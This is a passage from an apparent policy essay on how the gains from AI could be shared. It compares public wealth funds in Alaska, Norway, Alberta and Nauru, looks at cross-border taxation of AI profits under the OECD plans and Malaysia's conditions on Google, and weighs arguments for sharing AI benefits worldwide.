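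This objection applies to a fund that pays for its shares all at once. A fund that spends $50 billion at $100 a share and another $50 billion after the price drops to $25 owns 2.5 billion shares, compared with 1 billion if it had spent the full $100 billion at the start. The objection has little force against the Altman and Sanders plans, because the public would pay nothing for its shares.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, blames the 1990s bubble in technology shares on investors who overestimated how much of the gains from innovation would go to innovators rather than consumers. They made the same mistake as an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects to get rich at today's gold price, forgetting that his own gold will bring the price down. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, likewise expects that the first laboratory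 to build human-level AI will not capture the tens of trillions of dollars it hopes for.

The same reasoning can be applied to Anthropic's share price. At the first day's close the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. If that were 2.2 per cent of the value its technology creates, the total would be about $80 trillion. At the 9 per cent discount rate used earlier, Anthropic's technology alone would have to raise world output permanently by 6 per cent. If the company could keep 19 per cent of the value, a rise of 0.7 per cent would be enough. So investors are expecting an enormous effect on the economy, expecting Anthropic to keep far more than past innovators did, or paying too much. A public share in the company would be a poor bargain only if they are paying too much, and then mainly for a fund that had paid for its share.

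### What would show this view wrong

A fall in the labour share would count strongly against relying on markets if it were faster than earlier falls and largest in the industries that use AI most. At the start of this century, the labour share took about twelve years to fall six points. If the bureau's measure fell from 53 to 47 per cent by 2032, that would be twice as fast, and higher profits in the industries where AI had replaced most workers would be hard to attribute to anything but AI.

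A more direct test would be whether competition erodes AI companies' unusual profits. At Nordhaus's rate, the unusual profit from an innovation falls to about a third of its initial level after five years, so $50 billion from one generation of models should fall to about $16 billion. New models would keep bringing in new profits, so we would have to track how quickly competitors match each generation and how far its price then drops. If rivals caught up on quality but prices stayed high, Korinek and Vipra's concern about concentration would be the better guide.

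If federal revenue fell as a share of national income while the share going to profits rose, that would be a sign against relying on existing taxes. The case for existing taxes and markets would look much stronger if the labour share recovered, young workers' employment caught up and AI prices kept falling.

All of these tests take years, and on the realist view, by then workers may have lost the leverage to get a scheme adopted. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring the largest AI companies to publish their accounts whether or not they sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed detailed financial statements only because it wanted to go public. OpenAI has released only selected figures, so nobody outside the company can yet check whether competition is eroding its profits.

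## How long public funds and dividends have lasted

Waiting for better evidence would be less risky if workers could be sure that a sharing scheme would last once adopted. Alaska has paid most of its residents a dividend from a public fund every year from 1982 to 2026, but the dividend has shrunk while the fund has grown to more than $90 billion. Supporters of universal payments often argue that such schemes last because a politician who cuts a payment that everybody receives loses votes everywhere, and Alaska offers the longest test of that argument.

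### What Alaska's constitution protects

In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from the North Slope, Alaskans voted to amend their state's constitution to require the state to put at least 25 per cent of its royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without another amendment. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), Governor Jay Hammond proposed the fund because he thought this income belonged to future generations too, and because he wanted to stop legislators from wasting a sudden flood of money.

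The amendment doesn't protect the earnings on the principal. They go into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and since the 1980s the legislature has kept them in a separate account, the earnings reserve, that it can spend from.

An ordinary law sets Alaska's dividend. The legislature's first version, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in the state longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 the state paid everyone $1,000 instead, and later dividends followed a formula. Under the formula, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 per cent of the total and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, the state would take $3.15 billion and pay out half, $1.575 billion, which is $2,500 each for 630,000 people.

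### The vote of 1999 and the veto of 2016

In 1999 low oil prices and falling production left a gap of about $1 billion in Alaska's $2.3 billion budget. Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators wanted to spend part of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings on public services. Their plan promised a dividend of at least $1,700 in 1999 and 2000, then about $1,340 a year, rising with the value of the fund. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) put the plan to an advisory vote on 14 September.

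In 1999, Alaskans voted 83 per cent to 17 against using the Alaska Permanent Fund to balance the state budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*. Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund* reports that supporters of the plan spent $552,000 on the campaign, a third of it from large oil companies. The opponents included conservatives who wanted smaller budgets, environmentalists who wanted higher taxes on oil, and campaigners for the poor. The vote was only advisory, but the legislature didn't start taking a regular share of the fund's earnings for public services until 2018. This is the strongest evidence that a broad payment can attract enough public support to survive, since voters rejected a plan backed by the governor, most legislators and the oil industry.

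The dividend was much easier to cut without a public vote. After another fall in oil prices, the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for the 2016 dividend, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to reduce this to $695.65 million, and each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to secure future dividends. Overriding the veto would have taken three quarters of the 60 legislators, so a governor needed the support of only 16 to halve the dividend.

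State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature to set its own priorities. The amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding" with every other programme. Although it had looked automatic for more than thirty years, legislators had voted the money through every year since 1982.

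### Why the dividend shrank while the fund grew

Since 2018 a state law has let the legislature withdraw up to 5 per cent of the Alaska Permanent Fund's average value over five years to spend on services and dividends. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists every dividend up to 2024, and press reports give the two since then.

| Year | Dividend | Circumstances |
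|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 2000 | $1,964 | The year after the advisory vote |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last year in which the state followed the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Walker's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices |
| 2024 | $1,702 | |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Smallest ever after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,000 | Plus $200 for energy costs |

The ranking for 2025 comes from *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026), an article by KTOO, a public radio station in Juneau. It seems right, since the $331 Alaskans received in 1984 was worth slightly more than $1,000 in 2025 prices. The $1,340 payment in the plan that voters rejected in 1999 looks generous in hindsight. It would be worth about $2,600 in 2025 prices, although a later legislature could have cut it too.

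The dividend shrank mainly because the state came to depend on the fund. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the $91.9 billion fund now supplies about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The site uses AI to draft its articles, but the president of the state senate also says that the fund provides most of this money. In April 2026 the Alaska House cut the proposed dividend from about $3,800 to $1,500, and even the smaller dividend would have used about 15 per cent of the general-purpose budget, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), and one of them, Bert Stedman, asked whether people would rather have a school for their children or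 a large cheque.

Everyone in Alaska receives the same dividend, but a cut takes a much larger share of income from low earners. Cutting it by $2,000 costs someone who earns $20,000 a tenth of her income, and someone who earns $200,000 only 1 per cent. Alaska has no income tax, and if the state introduced one of 3 per cent instead of cutting the dividend, the higher earner would pay $6,000. She therefore has good reason to support the cut. Supporters of universal payments tend to expect every recipient to defend them, but Alaska's experience suggests that some high earners will not.

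Recipients have had some political influence. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend, but legislators would not fund it. In January 2026 he proposed a constitutional formula that would give residents half of each year's withdrawal. KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026) estimates that this would have paid about $3,200 each, so the $1,000 that Alaskans received was roughly a sixth of the withdrawal. An amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and then a majority of voters. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election to succeed Dunleavy, also wants to amend the fund's constitutional clause. Keithley, an Alaskan commentator, warns in *The fiscal amendment* (2026) that merging the fund's two accounts would protect the government's revenue, but that the dividend needs its own guarantee.

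The fund's protection also has gaps. Investment managers must earn about 7.6 per cent a year to cover the 5 per cent withdrawal and inflation, and they fell short in five of the past ten years, according to *Growing the Permanent Fund is good, but it forces decisions* (Persily, 2026). The constitution protects the principal in dollars but not in purchasing power. Unless the legislature tops it up, inflation of 2.6 per cent a year would cut its real value by about 40 per cent in twenty years. In September, Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reported that legislators had made no such transfer for the second year running, though new royalties still add to the principal.

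The limit on withdrawals is also an ordinary law. The Alaska Senate's *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law* distinguishes laws that order spending, such as the dividend formula, from laws that cap it. The state's highest court has held that formulas don't bind the legislature, but it hasn't ruled on whether caps do.

### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway has kept a much larger fund without paying anyone a dividend. Its parliament created the fund by ordinary law in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule of spending, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they put at 4 per cent of its value at first and at 3 per cent since 2017. The rule is closer to an agreement between parties, and governments may exceed the 3 per cent in a recession, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth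 Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI or Wealth* describes it as a restriction on lawmakers.

The money goes into the national budget. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the fund at $2.2 trillion and say its returns now contribute more to the budget than oil does. Three per cent of the fund is $66 billion a year, or nearly $12,000 for each Norwegian, which people receive as public services and lower taxes.

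Cross-party support has probably mattered more than the wording of the rule. The Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money. When it entered government in 2013, it took over the finance ministry but kept the rule, and its minister oversaw the reduction to 3 per cent.

The rule has also been easy to keep. In 2001, 4 per cent of the fund was less than $3 billion. Because the fund then grew quickly, governments have been able to spend far more oil money without breaking the rule, and even the lower rate required little sacrifice. Alaska's legislators faced a harder choice, since their fund grew more slowly while their other revenue fell. Norway also collects substantial taxes from its residents, so its ministers have other revenue to draw on in a bad year.

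### Britain, Alberta and Nauru

Britain earned a great deal from North Sea oil but, unlike Norway, created no national fund. Its oil revenue, which reached about 3 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s, went into the general budget. Liam Byrne, a Labour politician, argues on the website Progress that Britain "frittered away the proceeds" on tax cuts for a lucky few. It is hard to prove where the money went because the government mixed it with its other revenue. Without the oil money, ministers might have raised other taxes, spent less or borrowed more.

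John Hawksworth, an economist at the accountancy firm PwC, estimated in 2008 that a British oil fund could have been worth about £450 billion by then, or around £7,400 per person. Spending 3 per cent of it a year would have given each person about £220 annually. Norway had as much oil to share among less than a tenth as many people, so Britain wouldn't have matched Norway's fund per person even if it had saved all its oil revenue.

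The Canadian province of Alberta created a fund in the same year as Alaska. It initially saved 30 per cent of its oil and gas revenue, but under an ordinary law that could easily be changed. Later governments halved the deposits in the early 1980s and ended them in 1987, after oil prices fell. The fund still exists, but inflation reduced its real value over the next twenty years. Alaska kept depositing royalties in its fund through the same price crash because stopping would have required a statewide vote.

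Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, ran its fund down almost completely. After independence in 1968, the government put money from phosphate mining into trusts, which were worth around A$1.3 billion by the early 1990s. That was about A$130,000 per person, about as much per head as Alaska's fund holds today. As phosphate income fell, the government kept spending and borrowed heavily. The trusts bought hotels and office towers and lost money on a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. By 2002 they held little more than a tenth of their peak value, and in 2004 creditors took over the trusts' property in Australia.

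Nauru's constitution set up a long-term investment fund and banned withdrawals until phosphate could no longer support the population. The ban didn't prevent bad investments or loans secured on the trusts' assets, and few people had the financial records they would have needed to object. In 2015 Nauru set up a new fund, shared with foreign donors who help oversee it. The government can't withdraw money before 2033. Most states would refuse to accept this kind of outside enforcement.

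### The $5,000 Trump dividend

A payment can also fail because no fund backs it. On 9 September 2026 President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept both chambers of Congress. They lost both in November, so he did not have to fund the payments.

Trump probably could not have paid for the $5,000 dividend he proposed. One round of payments would have cost about $1.2 trillion, according to Rowland (2026), in *Trump’s $5,000 Dividend Proposal Uncertain Following Midterm Elections*. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, pointed to customs duties, which brought in $173.2 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. At that rate, one dividend would take nearly seven years of duties, even if the government used them for nothing else. Hindustan Times' *Trump $5,000 dividend* reported that the White House cited private investment and savings on government waste. Private investment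 isn't government revenue, though it may lead to some. Congress would also have had to approve the payment, and the Republican leader in the Senate called it a "good question" whether the votes were there.

Rowland counts two earlier promises since February 2025, one of cheques from savings on government spending and one of $2,000 from tariffs. Neither led to a payment. The administration did send $1,776 to more than 1.45 million members of the armed forces, using a housing allowance that Congress had already funded. Alaska, by contrast, has a fund whose earnings can pay for its dividend. Alaskans argue every year about the size of the dividend, but a governor who wanted to pay nothing would have to explain where the money was going.

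### How far oil is a guide to AI

Most of Alaska's oil lay under state-owned land, so the state could save its royalties without taking anything from anyone. AI profits belong to companies and their shareholders. A government that wants a fund of AI shares has to tax, buy or negotiate for them, and the owners can resist before the fund exists. The precedents are therefore weak evidence of how hard an AI fund would be to create, but better evidence of what might happen to it afterwards.

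Norway has been able to tax oil companies' profits at 78 per cent partly because the companies can't move an oilfield to another country. AI companies can move profits, and to some extent data centres, so a fund that relied on taxing them each year might receive less and less. Shares that the public already owns are safer, because the public keeps its stake wherever the company earns its money.

Alaska and Norway also spread their savings over thousands of investments. Few AI funds could do this at first, so one company's failure would cost an AI fund far more.

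Governments have an obvious reason to save oil revenue because oil runs out. AI profits may grow for decades, so politicians can more easily argue that later generations will be rich anyway. Hill and Menke describe Altman's plan as a trust that would use up its own assets. They value 5 per cent of six large companies at about $800 billion, and calculate that selling a tenth of the original shares each year would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years if share prices rose by 10 per cent a year. That would pay each American about $260 in the first year, $610 in the tenth, and nothing after that. If the fund sold only 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year, the payment would start at about $130 and reach $190 in the tenth year. Its total payments would not overtake the trust's until the twenty-first year, when the fund would still hold about $2 trillion, so a politician facing an election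 in two years has little reason to prefer the slower plan.

Alaska's dividend lost out to other state spending because oil revenue fell and the fund became the state's main source of money. The most worrying parallel is that a national government could face the same pressure if AI reduced its revenue from wage taxes. It would then turn to the fund to pay for schools and hospitals just when households most needed the dividend. S. 4825 would be exposed to this pressure because it leaves the yearly payment to Congress. The pressure would be weaker if the AI shares rose fast enough to pay for both, as Norway's fund has done.

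### Which design features the cases support

Four of the places in this comparison created a fund.

| Fund | Constitution protects the savings | Every resident receives a payment | Manager at arm's length from ministers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fund grew, payment shrank |
| Norway | No | No | Yes | Fund grew |
| Alberta | No | No | No, at first | Deposits stopped after eleven years |
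| Nauru | Yes, on paper | No | No | Fund almost disappeared |

Constitutional protection seems to help where courts and auditors can enforce it. The best comparison is between the Alaska and Alberta funds, which started in the same year, depended on the same commodity and went through the same price crash. But Norway's fund has done well without such protection, and Nauru's failed despite having it.

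Having an arm's-length manager is the feature that best matches how well these funds have lasted. A public corporation, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, runs Alaska's fund, and Norway's central bank runs Norway's. Ministers sat on the committee that directed Alberta's investments, and Nauru's government controlled its trusts. The manager's independence doesn't have to be in the constitution. In 2000, Alaskans voted down an amendment to put it there, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Measure 3, Permanent Fund Public Corporation Amendment (2000)*, and the corporation has continued to manage the fund under ordinary law. But a manager can protect only the investments, and Alaska's corporation has no say over how much of the withdrawal goes to residents.

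Alaska's dividend has probably survived because many people receive it, though this didn't stop it from shrinking. Norway's fund has lasted without sending anyone cheques.

The case for an automatic payment is indirect, because none of the four funds had one that a court would enforce. Alaska's dividend followed its formula while politicians treated it as automatic and shrank once they stopped. A constitutional guarantee would probably have kept it larger, but paying residents half of the 2026 withdrawal would have taken about $1.4 billion more than a $1,000 dividend did. The state would have had to find that money through taxes, savings or cuts to services, and if it had closed schools, Alaskans might have voted to remove the guarantee.

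Four funds are too few to show whether any of these features mattered or the results were luck. If none of the features had any effect and each fund had an even chance of having each one, a given feature would still match the results perfectly, present in both funds that grew and absent from the two that didn't, one time in sixteen. With three features, at least one would do so about 18 per cent of the time. The funds also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as population, the quality of the courts and how much oil or phosphate there was. A government that intends to save is more likely to appoint an independent manager, so the appointment may be a result of restraint rather than its cause.

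## Whether a scheme can reach gains across borders

Alaska, Norway, Alberta and Nauru all built their funds with money from resources on their own territory. Most countries couldn't start an AI fund that way, because the leading AI companies are American or Chinese and most of the largest data centres are in those two countries. Workers elsewhere may lose income to AI while the profit goes to shareholders their governments can't tax.

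Growiec and colleagues use a variable, ζ, for the fraction of capital that foreigners own. If AI capital earns 100 units in a country, residents receive 100 × (1 − ζ). If ζ is 0.8, they receive 20 units. A 25 per cent tax on domestic owners then collects 5 units, instead of the 25 it would collect if residents owned all the capital, and a 100 per cent tax would collect only 20.

Foreign ownership of capital can make a country look fairer. Suppose wages and capital income are 100 units each. If residents owned all the capital, its owners would receive half of residents' total income. If foreigners own 80 per cent of the capital, the resident owners receive only a sixth. Inequality among residents falls, but their total income is 40 per cent lower.

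A government can also tax foreign capital within its borders, though companies have some control over how much profit they report there. Suppose a local subsidiary runs a data centre at a cost of $1 billion a year, and its foreign parent pays it that sum plus 5 per cent. The local profit is $50 million, however much revenue the models running there generate. A country without data centres can tax only purchases by its own customers.

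### Taxing sales

Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. This would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because a company can move its headquarters and chips but not its customers.

However, customers may end up paying the tax. If competition keeps AI prices close to cost, a charge of $2 a month per user raises the price by about $2, so the money the government gives residents comes from the residents themselves. A company with no rivals would absorb some of the charge. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it absorbs half, so $1 comes out of foreign profit.

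A country could instead tax part of the company's worldwide profit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates international tax rules, drew up a plan for this called Pillar One. It would have divided a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10 per cent of revenue among the countries where their customers live. For a company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion, the amount divided would have been $7.5 billion, so a country with 1 per cent of its sales could have taxed $75 million. The plan could not take effect without the United States, which never ratified it. According to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, governments have asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work.

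Existing tax treaties are another obstacle, since many bar a country from taxing the business profits of a foreign company that has no fixed base there. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments at United Nations talks on a tax convention support a requirement to renegotiate those treaties.

Some countries have gone ahead alone with digital services taxes, which charge a few per cent of large technology companies' local revenue. The United States has used tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax to discourage them, according to Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments fell due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Britain kept its 2 per cent tax when it made its own trade deal with the United States that year,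 so American pressure doesn't always succeed.

### Malaysia's conditions on Google

On 25 November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he had told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund for citizens. They will look at several mechanisms, including the Sanders plan, which Anwar said he agreed with in principle (News, *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens*, 2026). The government hasn't explained who would pay into the fund or receive money from it.

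Malaysia can't copy the Sanders bill, which relies on Congress's power to make American companies issue shares. Its parliament has no such power over Alphabet, Google's parent. Malaysia could demand shares in Google's Malaysian subsidiary, but Alphabet largely decides how much profit that subsidiary makes.

Malaysia controls permission to build, electricity and water. Google plans to invest $15 billion there in 2027 and 2028. Infobae's *Google invertirá USD 15.000 millones en Malasia para centros de datos* (2026) reports that Google will pay for all its electricity and its grid connection. It will also build a reservoir and a treatment plant that will supply 65 million litres of drinking water a day, and hand them to the state government of Negeri Sembilan. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Google had accepted the conditions his government imposed. He put the water project at RM600 million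 ($146 million) and said Google would give 1,000 young Malaysians advanced training in AI. Google itself has announced programmes to train 800,000 people over five years.

The water project costs about 1 per cent of the investment, or roughly $4 for each Malaysian. Google might have paid for some of it anyway, because its data centres need water. The conditions therefore share very little of the gains from AI. What they do share is unusually secure, because nobody can move a reservoir abroad and its transfer does not depend on a yearly vote. Google estimates that the finished data centres will support 9,000 jobs, at wages 45 per cent above the national median.

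The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how a host country's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has built a mine or factory that it can't take away. Malaysia could likewise ask for more after Google has spent its $15 billion. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, and a company that feels cheated can put the next generation somewhere else. Other investors would notice too, and Malaysia, which has more than half of the data-centre capacity under construction in South-East Asia, would like to keep attracting them.

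### Buying shares abroad

A country that can't tax foreign owners can instead own capital abroad. The model by Growiec and colleagues leaves out income from such capital, but it would offset what foreign owners take out of the country. Like a stake in companies at home, capital abroad would also insure workers against being replaced by AI.

Existing funds already capture some gains from abroad. Malaysia's compulsory pension fund for private-sector workers, for example, manages more than RM1 trillion and invests over a third of it abroad. But members own the fund in proportion to what they paid in, so people who have earned little get little.

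Poorer countries can't buy large stakes in AI companies. One per cent of Malaysia's national income is about $4.5 billion, or $130 per person. At the price on Anthropic's first day of trading, the $4.5 billion would buy about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company. If the shares rose tenfold and the government paid out 4 per cent of their value annually, each person would receive about $50 a year. Malaysia would have to take the money from schools or hospitals now, and the shares could also fall.

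Foreign shareholders also depend on the laws of the country where the company is. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause, section 899, that would have raised taxes on American income earned by investors from countries whose taxes the US considered unfair. It would also have removed a tax exemption for foreign governments' funds. Congress dropped the clause, but it shows that a government could raise taxes on a foreign AI fund to put pressure on the fund's home country in a tax dispute.

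### Tax competition as a game

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of AI profit and can tax it at 25 or 15 per cent. If only one charges 25 per cent, 80 of its 100 units move to the other.

| | B charges 25% | B charges 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 25% | A gets 25, B gets 25 | A gets 5, B gets 27 |
| A charges 15% | A gets 27, B gets 5 | A gets 15, B gets 15 |

A and B each collect more by charging 15, whatever the other does. So both charge 15 and collect 15, although they would be better off if both charged 25. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

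The two countries play the game every year, which makes agreement easier. If A undercuts B, it gains 2 units this year and loses 10 in every later year, once B has cut its own rate. Two patient governments could keep to 25 per cent without a treaty.

A very small country is in a different position. Suppose it has only 1 unit of profit and faces a large neighbour with 100. If it charges 25 per cent, it collects 0.25 units a year. If it charges 15 per cent, it collects about 12 units in the first year, but only 0.15 a year once the neighbour has matched its rate. Undercutting leaves it better off unless it values next year's money at more than 99 per cent of this year's. This helps to explain why so many tax havens are small, and why a promise from all of them not to undercut would give little assurance.

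### How the global minimum tax works

The OECD's second plan, Pillar Two, doesn't rely on such promises. It sets a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, and if a haven taxes them at less than that, other countries can collect the difference. More than 60 countries had adopted it by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

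The country with the low rate may itself raise the company's tax to 15 per cent through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect the difference. If that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group operates may collect it between them.

Suppose a company moves 80 units of profit to a haven that charges 5 per cent. The haven collects 4 units, and the parent's country collects another 8 to bring the total to 15 per cent. The low rate doesn't attract companies, because they pay 12 units either way, and it gives 8 units to another government. The haven would do better to charge 15 per cent and keep all 12. The arrangement still works if one state defects, because the others can collect the tax without its cooperation.

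The minimum does not change the game in the table, because a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent can still lose it to one that charges 15. The rules also exempt some profit each year, eventually equal to 5 per cent of a company's payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, a country hosting $15 billion of data centres could leave $750 million of profit a year untaxed without triggering a top-up. Governments can therefore still compete for data centres, which are almost all equipment.

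Governments also have to check one another's laws. Until now each has assessed its own, but a framework published in September 2026 replaces this with review by other members, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). New guidance also closed a gap, so that a tax levied only on companies that would otherwise owe a top-up elsewhere will generally not count towards the 15 per cent.

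### What the United States obtained

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, stayed outside the system, the situation the third rule was meant to address. A proposed US provision, Section 899, would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the rule. In June 2025 Congress dropped it, and the G7 group of rich countries announced a separate arrangement for American companies, as Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) describes.

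The details took another six months to settle. A&O Shearman's *The side by side package and the global minimum tax* reports that some European Union states were still objecting in December, and that American opposition to digital services taxes and a tariff dispute added to the pressure. Under the final deal of 5 January 2026, other countries may not apply the second and third rules to groups with an American parent. The stated reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Any country with a similar tax system can apply for the same exemption, but the accounting network RSM notes that only the United States qualified on that date.

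American law taxes foreign profits at about 14 per cent, but it pools profits and foreign taxes across countries. Suppose an American company earns 50 units in a country with no tax and 50 in one that charges 28 per cent. Its average foreign tax rate is 14 per cent, so it owes little or nothing more. Under Pillar Two, leaving aside exemptions, it would owe another 7.5 units on the untaxed profit.

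The first rule, the domestic top-up tax, still applies to everyone. Ireland's finance bill of 2026 exempts American groups from the other two rules but keeps this tax on their Irish profits, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Malaysia has had such a tax since 2025, so it can collect up to 15 per cent of the non-exempt profit that Google reports there.

Without the second and third rules, a haven that repeals its domestic top-up tax can again attract American companies, and only Washington can collect the difference. Those companies would still face an American charge of 14 per cent, so the system hasn't collapsed. But other states never used their means of enforcement against the state whose companies mattered most for AI, and they have now given it up. The OECD's members will review the arrangement by 2029. The safest lesson for a tax on AI profits is that a country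 should rely on the part it can collect itself.

### Earlier promises to share benefits

The closest precedent for sharing the gains of a future industry is the seabed. In 1982 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared deep-seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind and set up an authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Mining companies would have had to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise. President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments removed the compulsory sales and the limits on production, and gave the largest economies more power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still hasn't. Commercial mining hadn't begun by 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under an American law that bypasses the authority. Rich countries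 had most of the sharing removed even though nobody was earning anything from the seabed yet, which is when sharing ought to be easiest to agree on.

The World Health Organization's influenza framework of 2011 started from a stronger bargaining position. In 2007 Indonesia stopped supplying samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the framework, companies that want samples sign contracts, in which vaccine makers promise the organisation part of their output in a pandemic, typically about a tenth, as gifts or at affordable prices. The industry is also supposed to pay about $28 million a year, and companies have paid most of it. No influenza pandemic has yet tested the promise of vaccines.

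Covid tested a weaker scheme, COVAX, an international programme to buy vaccines for poorer countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and delivered fewer than 1 billion. Rich governments had signed their own contracts first, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, stopped vaccine exports that spring. COVAX had delivered close to 2 billion doses only by the time it closed at the end of 2023, when far fewer people needed them.

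The influenza contracts have probably worked best because poorer countries could withhold something that companies needed. Malaysia's electricity and water give it a similar but smaller advantage. COVAX's recipients had nothing comparable, and a country with no data centres, no scarce minerals and few customers would have nothing comparable either.

### What rich countries owe abroad

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the strongest claim for sharing worldwide. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. One argument is that nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, the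 lucky have a duty to reduce the gap, and technology is one way to do it. Unlike a claim based on need, a claim based on this unfairness doesn't end when everyone has enough.

Other philosophers think citizens owe one another more than they owe foreigners. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that demands for equality arise among people who live under the same state, because that state makes laws in their name and forces them to obey. Americans would then owe Malawians relief from starvation but not an equal dividend. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that, on one common view of human rights, each state is responsible for its own residents first. When a state fails or can't cope, the duty passes to whoever is able to help, which could include AI companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think those who do help may owe more if others who could help refuse.

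Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, emphasise what poorer countries already contribute to AI, including minerals for hardware and low-paid work in developing it. They cite an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015. Much of that figure comes from valuing poor countries' labour and materials at rich countries' prices, a method many economists would reject. The argument does not depend on this estimate, because if a company underpaid or harmed workers in Kenya, it owes them compensation on almost any view, including Nagel's and Nozick's.

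The two sides disagree less about a first step than about the final share. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If Congress kept nine tenths of the Sanders dividend for Americans and gave the rest to that poorest tenth of the world, each American would receive about $930 instead of $1,030, and each of the poorest would receive about $43. Those who give priority to compatriots can accept this transfer as relief of need, and others can accept it as a start.

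Governments have a poor record of keeping even modest promises. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

### Models or chips instead of money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training; access to finished models; and money. Money is the most flexible, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. One way to share money is through an international fund that buys stock in AI companies and distributes the dividends.

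Access may be easier to get, because an extra user costs the company little and may later become a paying customer. Inventors have both withheld and shared useful technology in the past. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlen family of London surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for over a century, while mothers and babies died. In 1959 Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly around the world.

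Many people in poor countries lack the electricity or internet connection they would need to use an AI model. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. Prices for a given quality of model have fallen since, and free models exist, so the lack of electricity and connections may now be a bigger barrier than the subscription price. Access to a model also doesn't replace lost income, such as the wages of a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an AI system.

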